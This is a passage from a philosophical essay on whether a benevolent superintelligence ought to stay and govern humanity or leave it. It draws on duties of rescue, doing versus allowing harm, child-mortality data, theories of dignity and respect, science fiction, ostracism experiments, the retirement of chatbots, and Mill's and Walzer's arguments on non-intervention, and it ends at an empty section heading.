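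*When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* argues that a duty to assist depends not only on the burden on the helper but also on the burden on the person helped and the damage to ideals. Even if helping were no burden to the mind, people could lose their skills or their control over their own affairs. This is a serious problem for the third premise, because Singer's weaker principle applies only when nobody has to sacrifice anything morally significant, and self-government is morally significant. Anyone who wants to show that the mind must stay and keep running things therefore needs the stronger principle, and has to argue that self-government matters less than the lives at stake. The weaker principle is enough if the help doesn't reduce self-government, as when the mind only tells people how to cure a disease.

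### Taking away the net

A defender of departure might reply that the mind doesn't harm anyone by leaving, but only allows diseases to kill people. Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Fiona Woollard (2012), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, illustrates this with a mountain rescue. You are driving two badly injured men to hospital when you see a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If you stop for Charlie, the other two will die, so it seems permissible to drive on. But if the boulder were blocking your way, it wouldn't seem permissible to push it onto Charlie to get through, even though two people would again live and one would die.

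This distinction is a weaker excuse for the mind than it seems. A passer-by who leaves the child in the pond only allows harm, but still does wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Warren Quinn's view that killing someone takes much more justification than letting someone die, but that the two may be equally bad when neither is justified.

A mind that stops helping may also be doing more than allowing harm. In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, Jeff McMahan (1993) asks when stopping one's own help counts as letting someone die. In one of his examples, a man jumps from a burning building toward a self-standing net that a firefighter has placed below. McMahan thinks that an enemy who takes the net away kills the man, but that the firefighter only lets him die if she moves it to catch two other people. In another example, your accountant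 misunderstands you and is about to give a tenth of your income to save lives in a poor village. If you phone to stop him, you let the villagers die, but you don't kill them.

McMahan thinks that people who remove a protection merely let someone die if they provided it themselves and it either needs more from them or hasn't started working yet. Otherwise, he thinks removing it is closer to killing. He would probably judge a greater mind's departure as follows.

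| What the mind does as it leaves | Who provided the protection? | Is it already working without further help? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops treating patients | The mind | No | Letting die |
| Cancels a delivery of vaccine | The mind | No | Letting die |
| Demolishes a sea wall it built years ago | The mind | Yes | Closer to killing |
| Erases medical libraries that people wrote | People | Yes | Closer to killing |

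So the mind can stop work without killing anyone, but it can't tear down what it has finished. Pettit, who thinks the mind dominates people until it gives up its power, would want it to dismantle its equipment for moving asteroids. McMahan would probably allow this if no asteroid was coming, because the equipment would be like the firefighter's net before anyone had landed in it.

McMahan's 1993 definition also requires that the person who stops helping did not cause the need for help. If the medical schools closed because the mind was treating everybody, the mind may not meet this condition. Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, report that McMahan doesn't consider the condition strictly necessary. He thinks that if you infect a man, keep him alive and then stop, stopping is still letting him die, though it may turn your earlier act of infecting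 him into a killing.

Persson and Savulescu think that anyone who withdraws working life support causes a death. They suspect that McMahan calls some of these cases letting die only because he thinks they are permissible. For example, he says a machine that needs no further attention still needs more from its provider if it uses resources that properly belong to the provider, but who owns the resources is already a moral question. They also describe a patient whose body has adapted to a drug and who would die of shock without it. Whoever stops the drug gives him a new cause of death. People could be in this position after fifty years with a greater mind. If a city has grown up in a desert because the mind pumps its water, the inhabitants will die of thirst when the pumping stops, a danger they did not face before the mind came.

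At the end of his article, McMahan doubts that the distinction matters much, because he finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than the whole of a life that is lost. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, treat removing a barrier as a third category, between doing harm and allowing it. They think an agent must sacrifice the most to avoid doing harm, less to avoid removing a barrier, and least to avoid merely allowing harm. These differences matter even less when helping requires little sacrifice, so if the mind could prevent the deaths with almost none by anyone, it should do so in all three cases.

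### Keeping a cure secret

If people would need *T* years to find a set of cures by themselves, and the cures would prevent *D* deaths a year, a greater mind that withholds them allows about *D* × *T* preventable deaths. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) reports that in 2024 about 4.9 million children under five died, and that 2.3 million of them were newborns. If a greater mind had treatments that would save 4 million such children a year, and people would need 30 years to discover them, withholding the treatments would allow 4 million × 30 = 120 million deaths, about the population of Japan.

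This estimate is too high if people make progress along the way. If deaths fell steadily to zero over the 30 years, the total would be half as large, 60 million. But WHO reports that the decline in child mortality has slowed by more than 60% since 2015. UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), from the group that makes the United Nations' estimates, projects 27.3 million deaths between 2025 and 2030, or just over 4.5 million a year. Using separate figures, the Gates Foundation's *Three takeaways from the 2025 Goalkeepers Report* (2025) projected that deaths would rise in 2025 for the first time in a generation.

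If the mind publishes its treatments on the day it leaves, and people need three years to make and distribute them, the number of lives lost falls from 120 million to 12 million, even though the mind doesn't stay. Withholding the treatments is therefore much harder to justify than leaving. Knowing how to treat malaria doesn't stop people from governing themselves or give the mind more power over them.

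Real children are harder to help than the ones in this example, who die only because nobody has found the cures. WHO says that most child deaths in 2024 were preventable with proven, cheap methods and good healthcare, and UN IGME agrees that the tools already exist. Parrou and Kraus (2026), in *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled*, compare two boys born at the same moment, one in Oslo and the other in N'Djamena, the capital of Chad. The boy in N'Djamena is 39 times as likely to die before he is five, largely because he has worse access to good healthcare, which another medical textbook won't fix.

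Knowledge can still save many lives once people can use it. Parrou and Kraus report that nearly one child in four died before the age of five in 1950, compared with one in 27 in 2024. If one in 27 amounts to 4.9 million deaths, about 132 million children are born each year, and roughly 30 million of them would die at the 1950 rate. Medicine explains only part of the decline, since people also became richer and better fed. People achieved it without a greater mind, but it took them 74 years. A greater mind that had shared all its knowledge in 1950 could have saved many of the children who have died since.

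### What the mind can't write down

A greater mind could make its cures easy to use. A vaccine that works after one dose and doesn't need a refrigerator would reach many children whom today's vaccines miss. But many newborns die from complications that require somebody skilled at the birth. WHO attributes 36% of newborn deaths to complications of premature birth and another 21% to complications during labour and delivery. If the mind gave enough notice before leaving, it could train midwives who could then train others, so this benefit might last too.

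Some knowledge also goes out of date. WHO lists drug resistance among the reasons progress against malaria has slowed. A treatment that worked perfectly when the mind left might stop working twenty years later, and people would need to understand it well enough to invent a replacement.

| Benefit | What the mind could leave behind | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from malaria | A cheap vaccine and an explanation of how it works | Quick replacements when the parasite changes |
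| Safe births | Trained midwives | Better care than any midwife can give |
| Protection from asteroids | Telescopes and designs for rockets | An operator that nobody can bribe or threaten |
| Peace | Advice on treaties | A power that can disable weapons |

Peace is the hardest benefit to hand over, because countries in an arms race, like the fish farmers in Alexander's example, need somebody to enforce what they all know they should do. If wars broke out after the mind left, some children would also die of diseases it had left cures for. WHO reports that children in fragile and conflict-affected countries are nearly three times as likely to die before age five as children elsewhere.

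Protection from asteroids has a different problem, which is that anyone who knows how to push an asteroid away from the Earth also knows how to push one towards it. The mind might reasonably keep that knowledge to itself, and then people would be safe from asteroids only if it stayed nearby or came back in an emergency.

The argument from rescue is therefore decisive against taking away a malaria vaccine, but it shows that the mind should stay only if people can't get similar protection without it. The argument is strongest in the case of war, where the mind also restricts people's self-government the most.

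### "Dear Doctor"

In Star Trek, the explorers of Starfleet follow almost the opposite rule. The Prime Directive forbids them to interfere in the social, cultural or technological development of less advanced civilisations, or even to mention that other worlds exist. By the episode "Homeward", Starfleet has let sixty species die out rather than interfere. Governments have sometimes adopted a similar policy towards uncontacted peoples, and most of us adopt one towards wild animals, however much they suffer.

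"Dear Doctor" (2002), an episode of the series *Enterprise*, is set before the Prime Directive exists. The crew meet the Valakians, who are dying of a disease and beg for help. More than fifty million lives are at stake. The ship's doctor, Phlox, finds a cure for the disease, which is genetic. A second species on the planet, the Menk, is immune. The Valakians have been holding the Menk back, and Phlox thinks the Menk are developing new abilities. He decides that giving the Valakians the cure would be unethical. The captain, Jonathan Archer, leaves them a medicine that will ease their symptoms for ten years. In the original ending, Archer wanted to save the Valakians and Phlox wanted evolution to take its course, but the network asked for a different ending.

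Singer's principle and Scanlon's both imply that Phlox should have handed over the cure. The crew would have given up almost nothing, and the Valakians had asked for it. Evolution has no plan for him to fulfil. His concern for the Menk is more respectable, but nobody would let all the children in a country die of measles because its government mistreated a minority. Archer could have offered the cure and argued for better treatment of the Menk. That would have been interference, but withholding the cure was also interference, because it meant deciding which of two species should inherit a planet.

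The Prime Directive has better defences than this episode gives it. In "Symbiosis", another captain, Jean-Luc Picard, defends it by saying that whenever humans have interfered with a less developed civilisation, the results have been disastrous, however good their intentions. In "Patterns of Force", for example, a historian tries to give a planet the efficiency of Nazi Germany without its cruelty, and the government he creates turns genocidal. Starship captains are wise to be wary of such projects. A mind that could foresee the result would not start them, and would have much less reason to be wary of curing people.

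Even for Phlox, ignorance is a poor reason to withhold the cure. He doesn't know what the Valakians will do if they live or what the Menk will do without them, but he does know that millions of people will die without the cure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related difficulty raised by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. Almost anything we do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so if doing harm is worse than allowing it, we seem to have a reason to do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only if it increases somebody's risk, judged by what we could know beforehand. If she is right, a doctor may cure a child without worrying that one of the child's descendants will start a war.

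The Prime Directive may also keep Starfleet's captains from being corrupted by power. In "Who Watches the Watchers", villagers who discover the crew's technology begin to worship Picard. He hates this, but another captain might enjoy it. Starfleet can't be certain about every captain, so a strict rule may be safer than letting each one make exceptions. A greater mind may be harder to corrupt, but it wouldn't necessarily stay benevolent, and people would have no way to check. That is a good reason for it not to rule them, but not a reason to withhold a cure, because a mind that publishes the recipe and leaves has gained no power that could corrupt it.

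The defence of leaving that best fits a greater mind is respect for a people's own course, because it applies even if the helper has no weaknesses. If a people wants to keep its own medicine, the mind has a reason not to impose a better one, even if it can predict exactly how many lives that would save. But a people sets its course by making decisions, and the Valakians decided to ask for help with a genetic disease they hadn't chosen. Respect for their choices would stop Archer from redesigning their society against their will, but it's also a reason to give them the cure.

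### Who dies and who gains

Respect is more complicated when people disagree, or when those at risk are too young to decide. Suppose most adults want the mind to leave, and some children will die if it does. Adults already accept some deaths for the sake of freedom, as when they drive cars or fight wars of independence. But drivers risk their own lives as well as other people's, and they benefit from the roads. A child who dies of malaria at two never gets to vote, become a doctor or otherwise benefit from living in a country that runs its own affairs.

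Whether the adults' gains could outweigh such deaths depends partly on whether it is right to add up gains to different people. If the mind's departure would cause 4 million deaths a year in a world of about eight billion people, one person in every 2,000 would die each year. Someone who adds up benefits might think that a year of self-government for 2,000 people is worth more than one life. Scanlon would reject this sum because he compares people's complaints one at a time. A child who dies has a much stronger complaint than any single adult who loses a say over health policy. The comparison would be much closer if the adult had been living as a slave, but people in the fifty-year example already choose their own work, partners and religion.

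Defenders of departure could reply that nobody knows beforehand who will die. A mother might accept a small risk to her baby so that the baby could grow up in a self-governing country. If everyone faced the same risk and accepted it, nobody would be sacrificing other people's lives for their own freedom. This is probably the best argument for letting self-government outweigh some deaths, but it requires roughly equal risks, and the risks are unequal. If human-run healthcare remained as uneven as it is now, parents in Oslo could vote for the mind to leave at little risk to their children, while parents in N'Djamena would face a risk many times greater. Unless the mind first made their children about as safe as those in Oslo, the parents in N'Djamena could reasonably refuse.

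## Loss of relevance and wounded dignity

Even if the mind makes the children of N'Djamena as safe as the children of Oslo before it leaves, so that nobody dies from its absence, its departure could still hurt people. Some will have felt useless while it stayed, and some will feel rejected once it has gone. People might call either feeling a loss of dignity, but "dignity" has at least three meanings, and a greater mind can damage a person's dignity in one sense without damaging it in the others.

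Relevance means making a difference to things that matter through one's own efforts. A pharmacist loses it when a machine fills every prescription perfectly, even if her customers still like her. Self-respect is a person's sense that she counts and that her life is worth taking trouble over. Status dignity is the standing of someone whose claims and judgement others must take into account. A prisoner whose guards ignore everything he says has lost most of his status dignity, but he may keep his self-respect, and he is still highly relevant if he is the only person who knows where stolen money is hidden.

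### What nobody can take away

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a thing with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, but a person has dignity and can't be. He thought persons have dignity because they can govern themselves by reason and the moral law, so it doesn't rise with intelligence. A greater mind that could govern itself in this way would have the same dignity as a bus driver. It could replace a radiologist's work, which has a price, without making the radiologist any less of a person. Even enslaving people violates their dignity without removing it.

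So anyone who fears that people will lose their dignity to a greater mind must mean something other than Kant's kind. The obvious candidate is status dignity, because it depends on how others behave. The idea that everyone can claim it is fairly new. Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, argues that respect was fundamentally hierarchical, and that the egalitarian notion came mainly from the Enlightenment, above all from Kant. In the hierarchical sense, people would owe a greater mind a great deal of respect and be owed little in return.

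Stephen Darwall's "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977) explains how people can deserve equal respect despite very unequal merit. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's character or accomplishments, and people deserve different amounts of it. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding what to do, and everyone deserves it equally. A greater mind might have little appraisal respect for human mathematics, and it might be right. It fails to show recognition respect only if it gives people's claims no weight in decisions that concern them.

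Darwall's later work connects recognition respect with accountability, the authority people have to make demands of one another. Humphries (2021), in *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect*, starts from that account and argues that people who value such respect should be more sympathetic to the republican ideal of not being vulnerable to others. If he is right, it isn't enough for a greater mind to listen to everyone courteously, because people would still be vulnerable to it and so fail Pettit's eyeball test.

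The distinction between the two kinds of respect also applies to how people regard themselves. Thomas Hill, in "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973), describes a man who thinks so little of his achievements that he believes he has forfeited rights other people have. Hill thinks the man has misunderstood his rights, since he never had to earn them. Someone who has spent her life beside a greater mind could easily make the same mistake. Even though her opinion on tax policy would be worse than the mind's, she would be wrong to conclude that nobody needs to ask her for it.

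### Demeaned either way

A greater mind may seem bound to insult people whatever it does:

1. If it stays and looks after people, it treats them as unable to run their own lives, which demeans them.
2. If it leaves, it treats them as not worth staying for, which also demeans them.
3. It has to stay or leave.
4. So it demeans them either way.

The first premise is too strong. Suppose a patient who can't walk needs a nurse to lift her. One nurse asks first and waits for her answer, while another talks over her head to her daughter. Both are stronger than the patient, but only the second demeans her. A greater mind could behave like the first nurse. But people would be wise to say yes to it on most questions, and after a few decades of saying yes they might not notice if it stopped asking.

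The second premise depends on what "not worth staying for" means. It could mean that the mind finds people dull, which would hurt, but nobody has a right to be found interesting. It could also mean that the mind gives people's needs no weight. That would be a failure of recognition respect, but a benevolent mind by definition does give them weight. The mind could also have many other reasons for leaving, and pupils don't usually take a teacher's retirement as a judgment on them.

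Still, someone could resent the mind's care for years and then resent its departure without being inconsistent. Both times, her complaint might be that the mind decided without her.

### Crumbs from the table

Ted Chiang's story "The Evolution of Human Science" is about people who lose their relevance but almost nothing else. Chiang (2000) first published it in the journal *Nature*, under the title "Catching crumbs from the table", as an editorial from an imaginary journal of the future. In the story, no one has sent the journal a report of original research for twenty-five years. A gene therapy that works only on embryos produces metahumans, who share their findings through a direct neural link that ordinary brains can't use. Everyone else gets translations, which even the most brilliant humans find puzzling.

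Some human scientists have given up. The rest interpret metahuman work, which the editor calls hermeneutics. One group has experimental support for its reading of some ten-year-old papers on genetics. Others take metahuman devices apart to find out what physics they rely on. The most speculative researchers use a portable neutrino detector to study, from a distance, a particle collider that metahumans have installed under the Gobi Desert. The detector is also a metahuman device that nobody fully understands.

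Critics of this work compare it to Native Americans researching bronze when they could get steel tools from Europeans. The editor replies that the comparison would fit better if humans were competing with metahumans, but humans live in an economy of abundance and are in no danger of extinction or assimilation. The story is therefore a useful test, because poverty and fear can't explain what bothers the scientists, which is that they will probably never make an original contribution again.

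The metahumans don't seem to despise anyone. The editor says only that their advantages tend to make them "unaware of our concerns", and finds some hope in this, since human researchers might notice something the metahumans have missed. The editor's example is a therapy that would gradually raise an ordinary adult to a metahuman's level, so the best argument given for human science is that it might one day let people become more than human.

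Chiang's metahumans haven't left, and they keep publishing faster than anyone can interpret their work. If a greater mind left and its cures stayed behind, doctors would be in a similar position at first. But they would have a finite body of work to study, and once malaria became resistant to the treatments in it, people would have to do original research again. The mind could also write its explanations for human readers, which the metahumans don't bother to do. Saving the children's lives would easily justify a few decades spent interpreting the mind's work.

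The editorial also mentions the parents of metahumans, who can either let a child join metahuman culture and watch the child become incomprehensible to them, or forbid it, which for a metahuman is a severe deprivation. Almost no parents choose the therapy any more.

### The busy adult

In *The Time Wanderers*, a 1980s Soviet novel by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, the people who change are adults. Two investigators, Maxim Kammerer and Toivo Glumov, look into a series of unexplained events and blame an alien civilisation. The events turn out to be the work of the Ludens, a secret society whose members were born human but have latent mental powers that most people lack. Their name comes from *lyudi*, the Russian for "people". It also alludes to *Homo ludens*, "man the player", and is an anagram of *nelyudi*, "inhuman people", which is how they believe some humans see them.

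One of them, Logovenko, admits that Ludens vary in how they feel about everybody else, but says the typical attitude is that of "an experienced and very busy adult for a cute but terminally annoying kid", in a passage quoted by the storytelling wiki TV Tropes. He then asks his listeners to picture that attitude between a Luden and his father, his best friend or his teacher. Glumov, who has spent the novel hunting for alien meddlers, learns that he could become a Luden himself. The idea horrifies him, but he eventually becomes one and disappears from the lives of the people who love him.

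Ordinary people in the novel don't lose much relevance, since they still run their own civilisation. They don't necessarily lose status dignity either, since a busy adult who finds a child annoying will usually still pull her out of a pond and may let her choose her own lunch. Glumov's family lose the interest of someone whose interest mattered to them. People who had never met a greater mind couldn't lose that. In the fifty-year example, though, many people will have talked to the mind since they were small, and some of them will feel more like Glumov's wife than like a nation regaining control of its defence policy.

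### Ashamed in front of a machine

The German-Jewish philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) thought people could feel inferior to machines that had no attitude towards them. In his main book, *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956; English translation 2025), he describes visiting an exhibition of new machines with an acquaintance, who grew quiet and hid his hands behind his back. Anders thought the man was ashamed that his hands were so clumsy compared with the machines.

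Anders called this Promethean shame, after the Titan who gave people fire. Grigenti, in *Günther Anders*, explains it as the shame people feel at the embarrassingly high quality of things they have made themselves. Most people take no part in designing or building a machine and encounter it as something to buy. Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026) quotes Anders as saying that products are therefore more likely to be "proof of one's own insufficiency than evidence of one's power".

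Chiang's editor ends by trying to restore human pride, pointing out that the humans who invented the technology that made metahumans possible were no smarter than the editorial's readers. This may console a retired engineer, but it will do less for a thirty-year-old in the fifty-year example, who was born two decades after other people built the mind.

If Anders is right, the mind's departure won't end the shame. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* points out that people can feel Promethean shame without another human or a god to see them. Remembering the mind or seeing one of its devices on a shelf would be enough. The shame might also make people want to be more like machines, a wish that Chiang's editor expresses politely by hoping for an upgrade.

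It isn't clear how widespread the feeling is. In *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, Dawsey (2026) notes that Anders thought industrial workers longed to overcome their bodily limits to keep up with production. Dawsey, writing for a socialist magazine, complains that Anders blames mechanisation for this and says little about capitalism. The complaint is reasonable. Few people are ashamed that they can't outrun a car, but a packer whose employer will sack her if she is slower than the machine has a good reason to hate being slow.

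### Nobody passes the ball

Psychologists have tested how much it hurts when a machine ignores someone, mostly with a computer game called Cyberball. The player tosses a ball on the screen with two or more others controlled by the program. Players in one group get their fair share of throws. Players in the other group get one or two at the start and then watch everyone else play. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, a meta-analysis of 120 of these studies, reports that more than 19,500 people have played the game.

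Players usually believe that the others are real people, but in *How low can you go*, by Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), some knew they were playing with a computer. The researchers wanted to make the experience too trivial to hurt, but players whom the computer left out still reported less belonging, control, self-esteem and sense of meaningful existence. The effect was comparable to being left out by people. In a second experiment, being left out hurt about as much even when players were told that the others, human or computer, were only following a script. According to *Facing ostracism*, later studies found that it also hurt when players lost money each time they got the ball, or when they thought the others belonged to the Ku Klux Klan.

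In *Excluded by Robots*, Erel, Cohen and colleagues (2021) had 36 people play a physical ball-tossing game with two robots that look nothing like people. One resembles a desk lamp and the other is a ball that rolls on a dome. The players, in three groups of twelve, got 4, 13 or 29 of the 39 tosses in about five minutes. Those who got only 4 felt less control, belonging and meaningful existence than those who got 13. Their self-esteem wasn't significantly lower, though a study this small could have missed a difference. One player said he could have left and no one would have noticed, and another wondered whether she had done something wrong. Several were surprised that they minded, because they knew these were machines.

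People seem to tolerate being overlooked to some extent. In *Beyond Attention* (Arlinghaus, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a humanoid robot interviewed 35 students in groups of five. An equal share of its attention would have been 20%, but feelings of exclusion rose sharply only among students who got less than about 11%. Most students thought the robot's choices depended on where they were standing.

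How much being ignored hurts also depends on who does it. Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zu asymmetrischen Teamdynamiken in der Mensch-Roboter Kollaboration erschienen* (2026) summarises an experiment by Arlinghaus, Mambilla and Maier, in which 117 people imagined or met a co-worker in a factory setting who included them or left them out. Exclusion hurt most when the co-worker was human and least when it was an industrial robot. People took a human's behaviour personally and put a robot's down to a mechanical or programming problem. This doesn't fit neatly with the 2004 result, but people would probably react to a greater mind's departure as they did to a human's exclusion, because they couldn't put it down to a programming problem for long.

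These experiments last minutes, and the hurt they measure is real but small. They also model the wrong event, because an excluded player has to watch the others enjoy themselves, as people living beside Chiang's metahumans would, whereas people whom a greater mind has left have no game to watch. *A Carryover Effect in HRI*, a follow-up by Erel, Carsenti and Zuckerman, tested whether exclusion by robots changes how people then behave towards other people. According to NoCamels' *Friend or Foe* (2023), people who had barely got the ball put their chairs right next to a human interviewer and were more willing to fill in a questionnaire than those who had got a fair share, who sat across from her. People whom a greater mind had left might likewise turn to one another, and might also be unusually ready to do as they were told.

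### When a companion closes

Losing a companion chatbot is closer to a departure, because people have lost them after months of daily conversation. When the companion app Soulmate was shut down by its company in 2023, Jaime Banks asked 58 users about the loss in the days before and after. Most experienced it as a death, some metaphorically and some literally. Many planned for it with the companion, and most tried to save its personality and recreate it on another service. According to Syracuse University, where Banks works, a few users were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. Banks worries that users may grieve without support because nobody around them recognises the loss.

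A much larger protest followed in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. The company restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then retired it in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it, for example in a creative business. One user wished for a chance to say goodbye to a chatbot called Hugh. Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants.

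Lai also looked for the language of rights, such as choice, consent and a say in decisions. It appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice and 14.9% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the strongest words, such as "forced", it appeared in about half. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. The link with rights is partly to be expected, since complaining about a lost choice is already close to complaining about a right. But the results suggest that people had two separate grievances. Some missed a friend, and some objected that nobody had asked them, which is a complaint about status dignity. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protest as grief and not as a rational judgement about lost capability. That reading leaves out the second grievance and the people whose work suffered.

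These losses are poor evidence of how a whole civilisation would react. Lai's posts all used the protest's hashtag and came from only 381 accounts, including organisations and automated accounts, and Banks's users had chosen to have an artificial companion. OpenAI made the decision, so users weren't rejected by GPT-4o itself, and most of the anger was at the company. Everybody else carried on as usual, whereas if a greater mind left, everyone would lose it on the same day. People could share their grief, but they might also lose their medical care. The studies support the modest claim that some people will grieve for a mind they talked to every day and some will object to having had no say, but they can't show how many people would react this way or how long the grief would last.

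### How it says goodbye

Imagine that a village doctor is leaving. She might go without a word, leave a note saying that the villagers' health is their own affair, or call a meeting to give her reasons and answer questions. The villagers lose their doctor in each case, and their initial hurt might not differ much either, judging by the players who knew that a computer was following a script.

People who find the surgery empty have to guess whether she left out of respect or indifference. Some will guess, like the player in the robot experiment, that they did something wrong.

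The mind could leave some sign of regard. The writer Robert Fuller imagines superintelligent machines that set off to explore the galaxy while "reserving an honored place" for humanity. Fuller means this as a hopeful scenario, and it would probably help people's self-respect somewhat. But people honour their great-grandparents without consulting them. An honoured place gives people status dignity only if they also get an answer when they object.

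A greater mind that explains why it is leaving people alone comes closer to showing them recognition respect, because giving people reasons treats them as able to judge reasons. The explanation may hurt more than silence. It is humbling to hear "You stop learning when I am here", and worse to hear "I am bored." Asimov's Machines hid the truth to spare people's pride, which protected people's self-esteem but undermined their standing. A mind that takes recognition respect seriously would have to protect their standing, even at the risk of hurting their self-esteem.

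Studies of chatbots suggest some of what an explanation should contain. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that ending a relationship with a chatbot isn't harmful in itself, but that cutting it off without helping the user through the transition is. A forum summary of that work, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, reports that people who aren't sure whether the companion has gone may suffer "ambiguous loss" and keep trying to get it back. This is a problem for a mind that plans to return in an emergency, because some people would never stop hoping and would treat every bad winter as an emergency. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that users in the later protests about GPT-4o discussed notice periods and the pace of retirement as well as what they had loved about the model.

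According to the same forum summary, people generally found more closure in endings they had chosen themselves. If people sent the mind away, nobody would have judged them not worth staying for, so the second premise of the dilemma would fail, but only for those who had wanted the mind to go. Those who had wanted it to stay would have been outvoted and would still have lost it.

### Second best

A simpler reply to the fear of irrelevance is that people's lives aren't trivial just because someone else is more capable. A midwife who delivers sixty babies a year matters to sixty families, even if an obstetrician in the capital would do it better. Her work would stop making a difference only if the obstetrician attended every birth, and a greater mind that has left is not there to do people's work for them.

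Whether people would feel relevant after the greater mind left depends on what they compare themselves with. In "Our Cosmic Insignificance" (2014), the philosopher Guy Kahane argues that humanity's significance in the universe depends on what other intelligent life exists. If there is none, people are tremendously significant, because almost everything of value is on Earth. If there are many greater civilisations, people are much less significant. On this view, the mind's departure doesn't change humanity's cosmic significance, since the mind still exists somewhere, and anyone who badly wants to be cosmically significant has a reason to hope that it has been destroyed.

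Most people's sense of mattering depends more on those around them. The psychologist Herbert Marsh and others have found that pupils of the same ability tend to think less of themselves academically when their classmates are stronger, which Marsh calls the big-fish-little-pond effect. Pupils don't seem to be troubled by better mathematicians in other countries. If adults are similar, a mind that had gone out of sight would soon stop making them feel small. Chiang's scientists and Anders's acquaintance are evidence against this, but they still had the superior machines in front of them.

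People would stop comparing themselves with the greater mind soonest if they forgot it. Their grandchildren might think of it much as people now think of Newton, with admiration and no particular shame. But a mind that had explained its reasons to everybody and left a library of cures would be very hard to forget, and every medical student would begin by reading that library.

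## Weaker peoples and wild animals: cases in which humans had to choose

There has been no case of a greater mind leaving anyone alone. But strong human societies have often had to decide whether to rule weaker ones, help them or keep away, and people face a similar decision about wild animals. Humans are the stronger side in these cases, and some of the results are known.

### Mill's rule

John Stuart Mill published the best-known argument for leaving other peoples alone in the same year as *On Liberty*. Mill's *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859) asks whether a free country may send its army to help foreigners overthrow their own government. His answer is generally no:

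1. A people stays free only if enough of its members will resist anyone at home who tries to take their freedom away.
2. The only good test of whether they will is whether they are willing to face hardship and danger to win it.
3. The struggle also teaches them to value freedom and to put their country's interests before their own.
4. So freedom that foreigners win for a people seldom lasts.
5. So foreigners should seldom intervene.

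Mill knew the obvious reply, that people can't learn to be free until they are free. He would have accepted it if intervention really freed them, but he expected a general or a group of conspirators to take over within a few years.

Mill's rule doesn't apply when a foreign power is holding a people down, because people who love freedom can still lose to a much larger army. In 1849 Russia helped Austria crush a revolt in Hungary that had looked likely to succeed. Mill thought Britain would have been right to threaten to join the Hungarian side.

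The fourth step is too pessimistic as a general claim. After 1945 the Allies imposed democratic institutions on Japan and shaped those of West Germany, and both countries have kept them. But both had some earlier experience of parliaments, and many other attempts to install democracy by force have gone worse.

Mill's argument is awkward for people who want a greater mind to leave. If the mind hands back control of defence because it thinks people ought to have it, their freedom will have been a gift, and nobody will know whether they would fight to keep it. But nobody could win a struggle against a greater mind, so failing to free themselves from one wouldn't show that people cared too little about freedom, just as the Hungarians' defeat didn't.

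The argument also applies only to political institutions. A measles vaccine works just as well for people who did nothing to invent it. The politician Richard Cobden, in *Nonintervention*, was stricter than Mill and held that no state may use force in another's domestic affairs without its consent, even to benefit it, but his rule still allows a country to accept a vaccine.

### Who counts as a people

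Mill meant his rule only for "civilized" nations. He thought that "barbarians" had no rights as a nation, except to treatment that would make them fit to become one as soon as possible. This was partly because he believed they couldn't be trusted to keep the same rules in return and would probably benefit from conquest. He had worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. In *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, a chapter of his 1861 book on representative government, he wrote that Britain should let its colonies go if, after a full trial of union, they deliberately wanted to leave, but he meant settler colonies such as Canada, not India.

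A greater mind could say about all of humanity what Mill said about India. It might regard Britain in 1859 and the world today as about equally unready. Mill's rule, like Groll's right against paternalism, protects people from such a mind only if the threshold for readiness is fixed.

The political theorist Michael Walzer revised Mill's rule in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He drops the exception for "barbarians" and presumes that every political community has a right to work out its own institutions, but he permits intervention to stop massacre, enslavement or mass expulsion. His main example is India's invasion of East Pakistan in 1971, which ended the killings that had forced millions to flee, the refugees Singer was writing about. In *Mill's "A few words on non-intervention"*, Walzer (2007) recalls that Mill's essay was a favourite of the movement against the Vietnam War, which took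 seriously Mill's idea that the freedom of the Vietnamese depended on the Vietnamese.

In a 1980 article, Walzer imagined that Sweden could turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat by putting a chemical in the water supply. The Algerians would lose their political and religious culture but wouldn't miss it, and they would be well governed. Walzer thinks Sweden shouldn't use the chemical. Mill's main objection to intervention, that institutions imposed from outside don't last, doesn't apply here because these would. Walzer must therefore believe that a people's own political life is worth protecting even from someone who could reliably improve it. If he is right, it is also worth protecting from a greater mind that never makes mistakes.

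Jeff McMahan thinks Walzer and others protect states too much. In *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination*, he argues that sovereignty matters mainly because it expresses and protects the self-determination of peoples, and he denies that respect for self-determination rules out almost all intervention. A dictator who imprisons the opposition has little ground to object that foreigners are interfering with his people's decisions. A greater mind that accepted this view would have reasons to return besides an approaching asteroid. It would also keep the large power of deciding which governments spoke for their people.

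### "For their own good"

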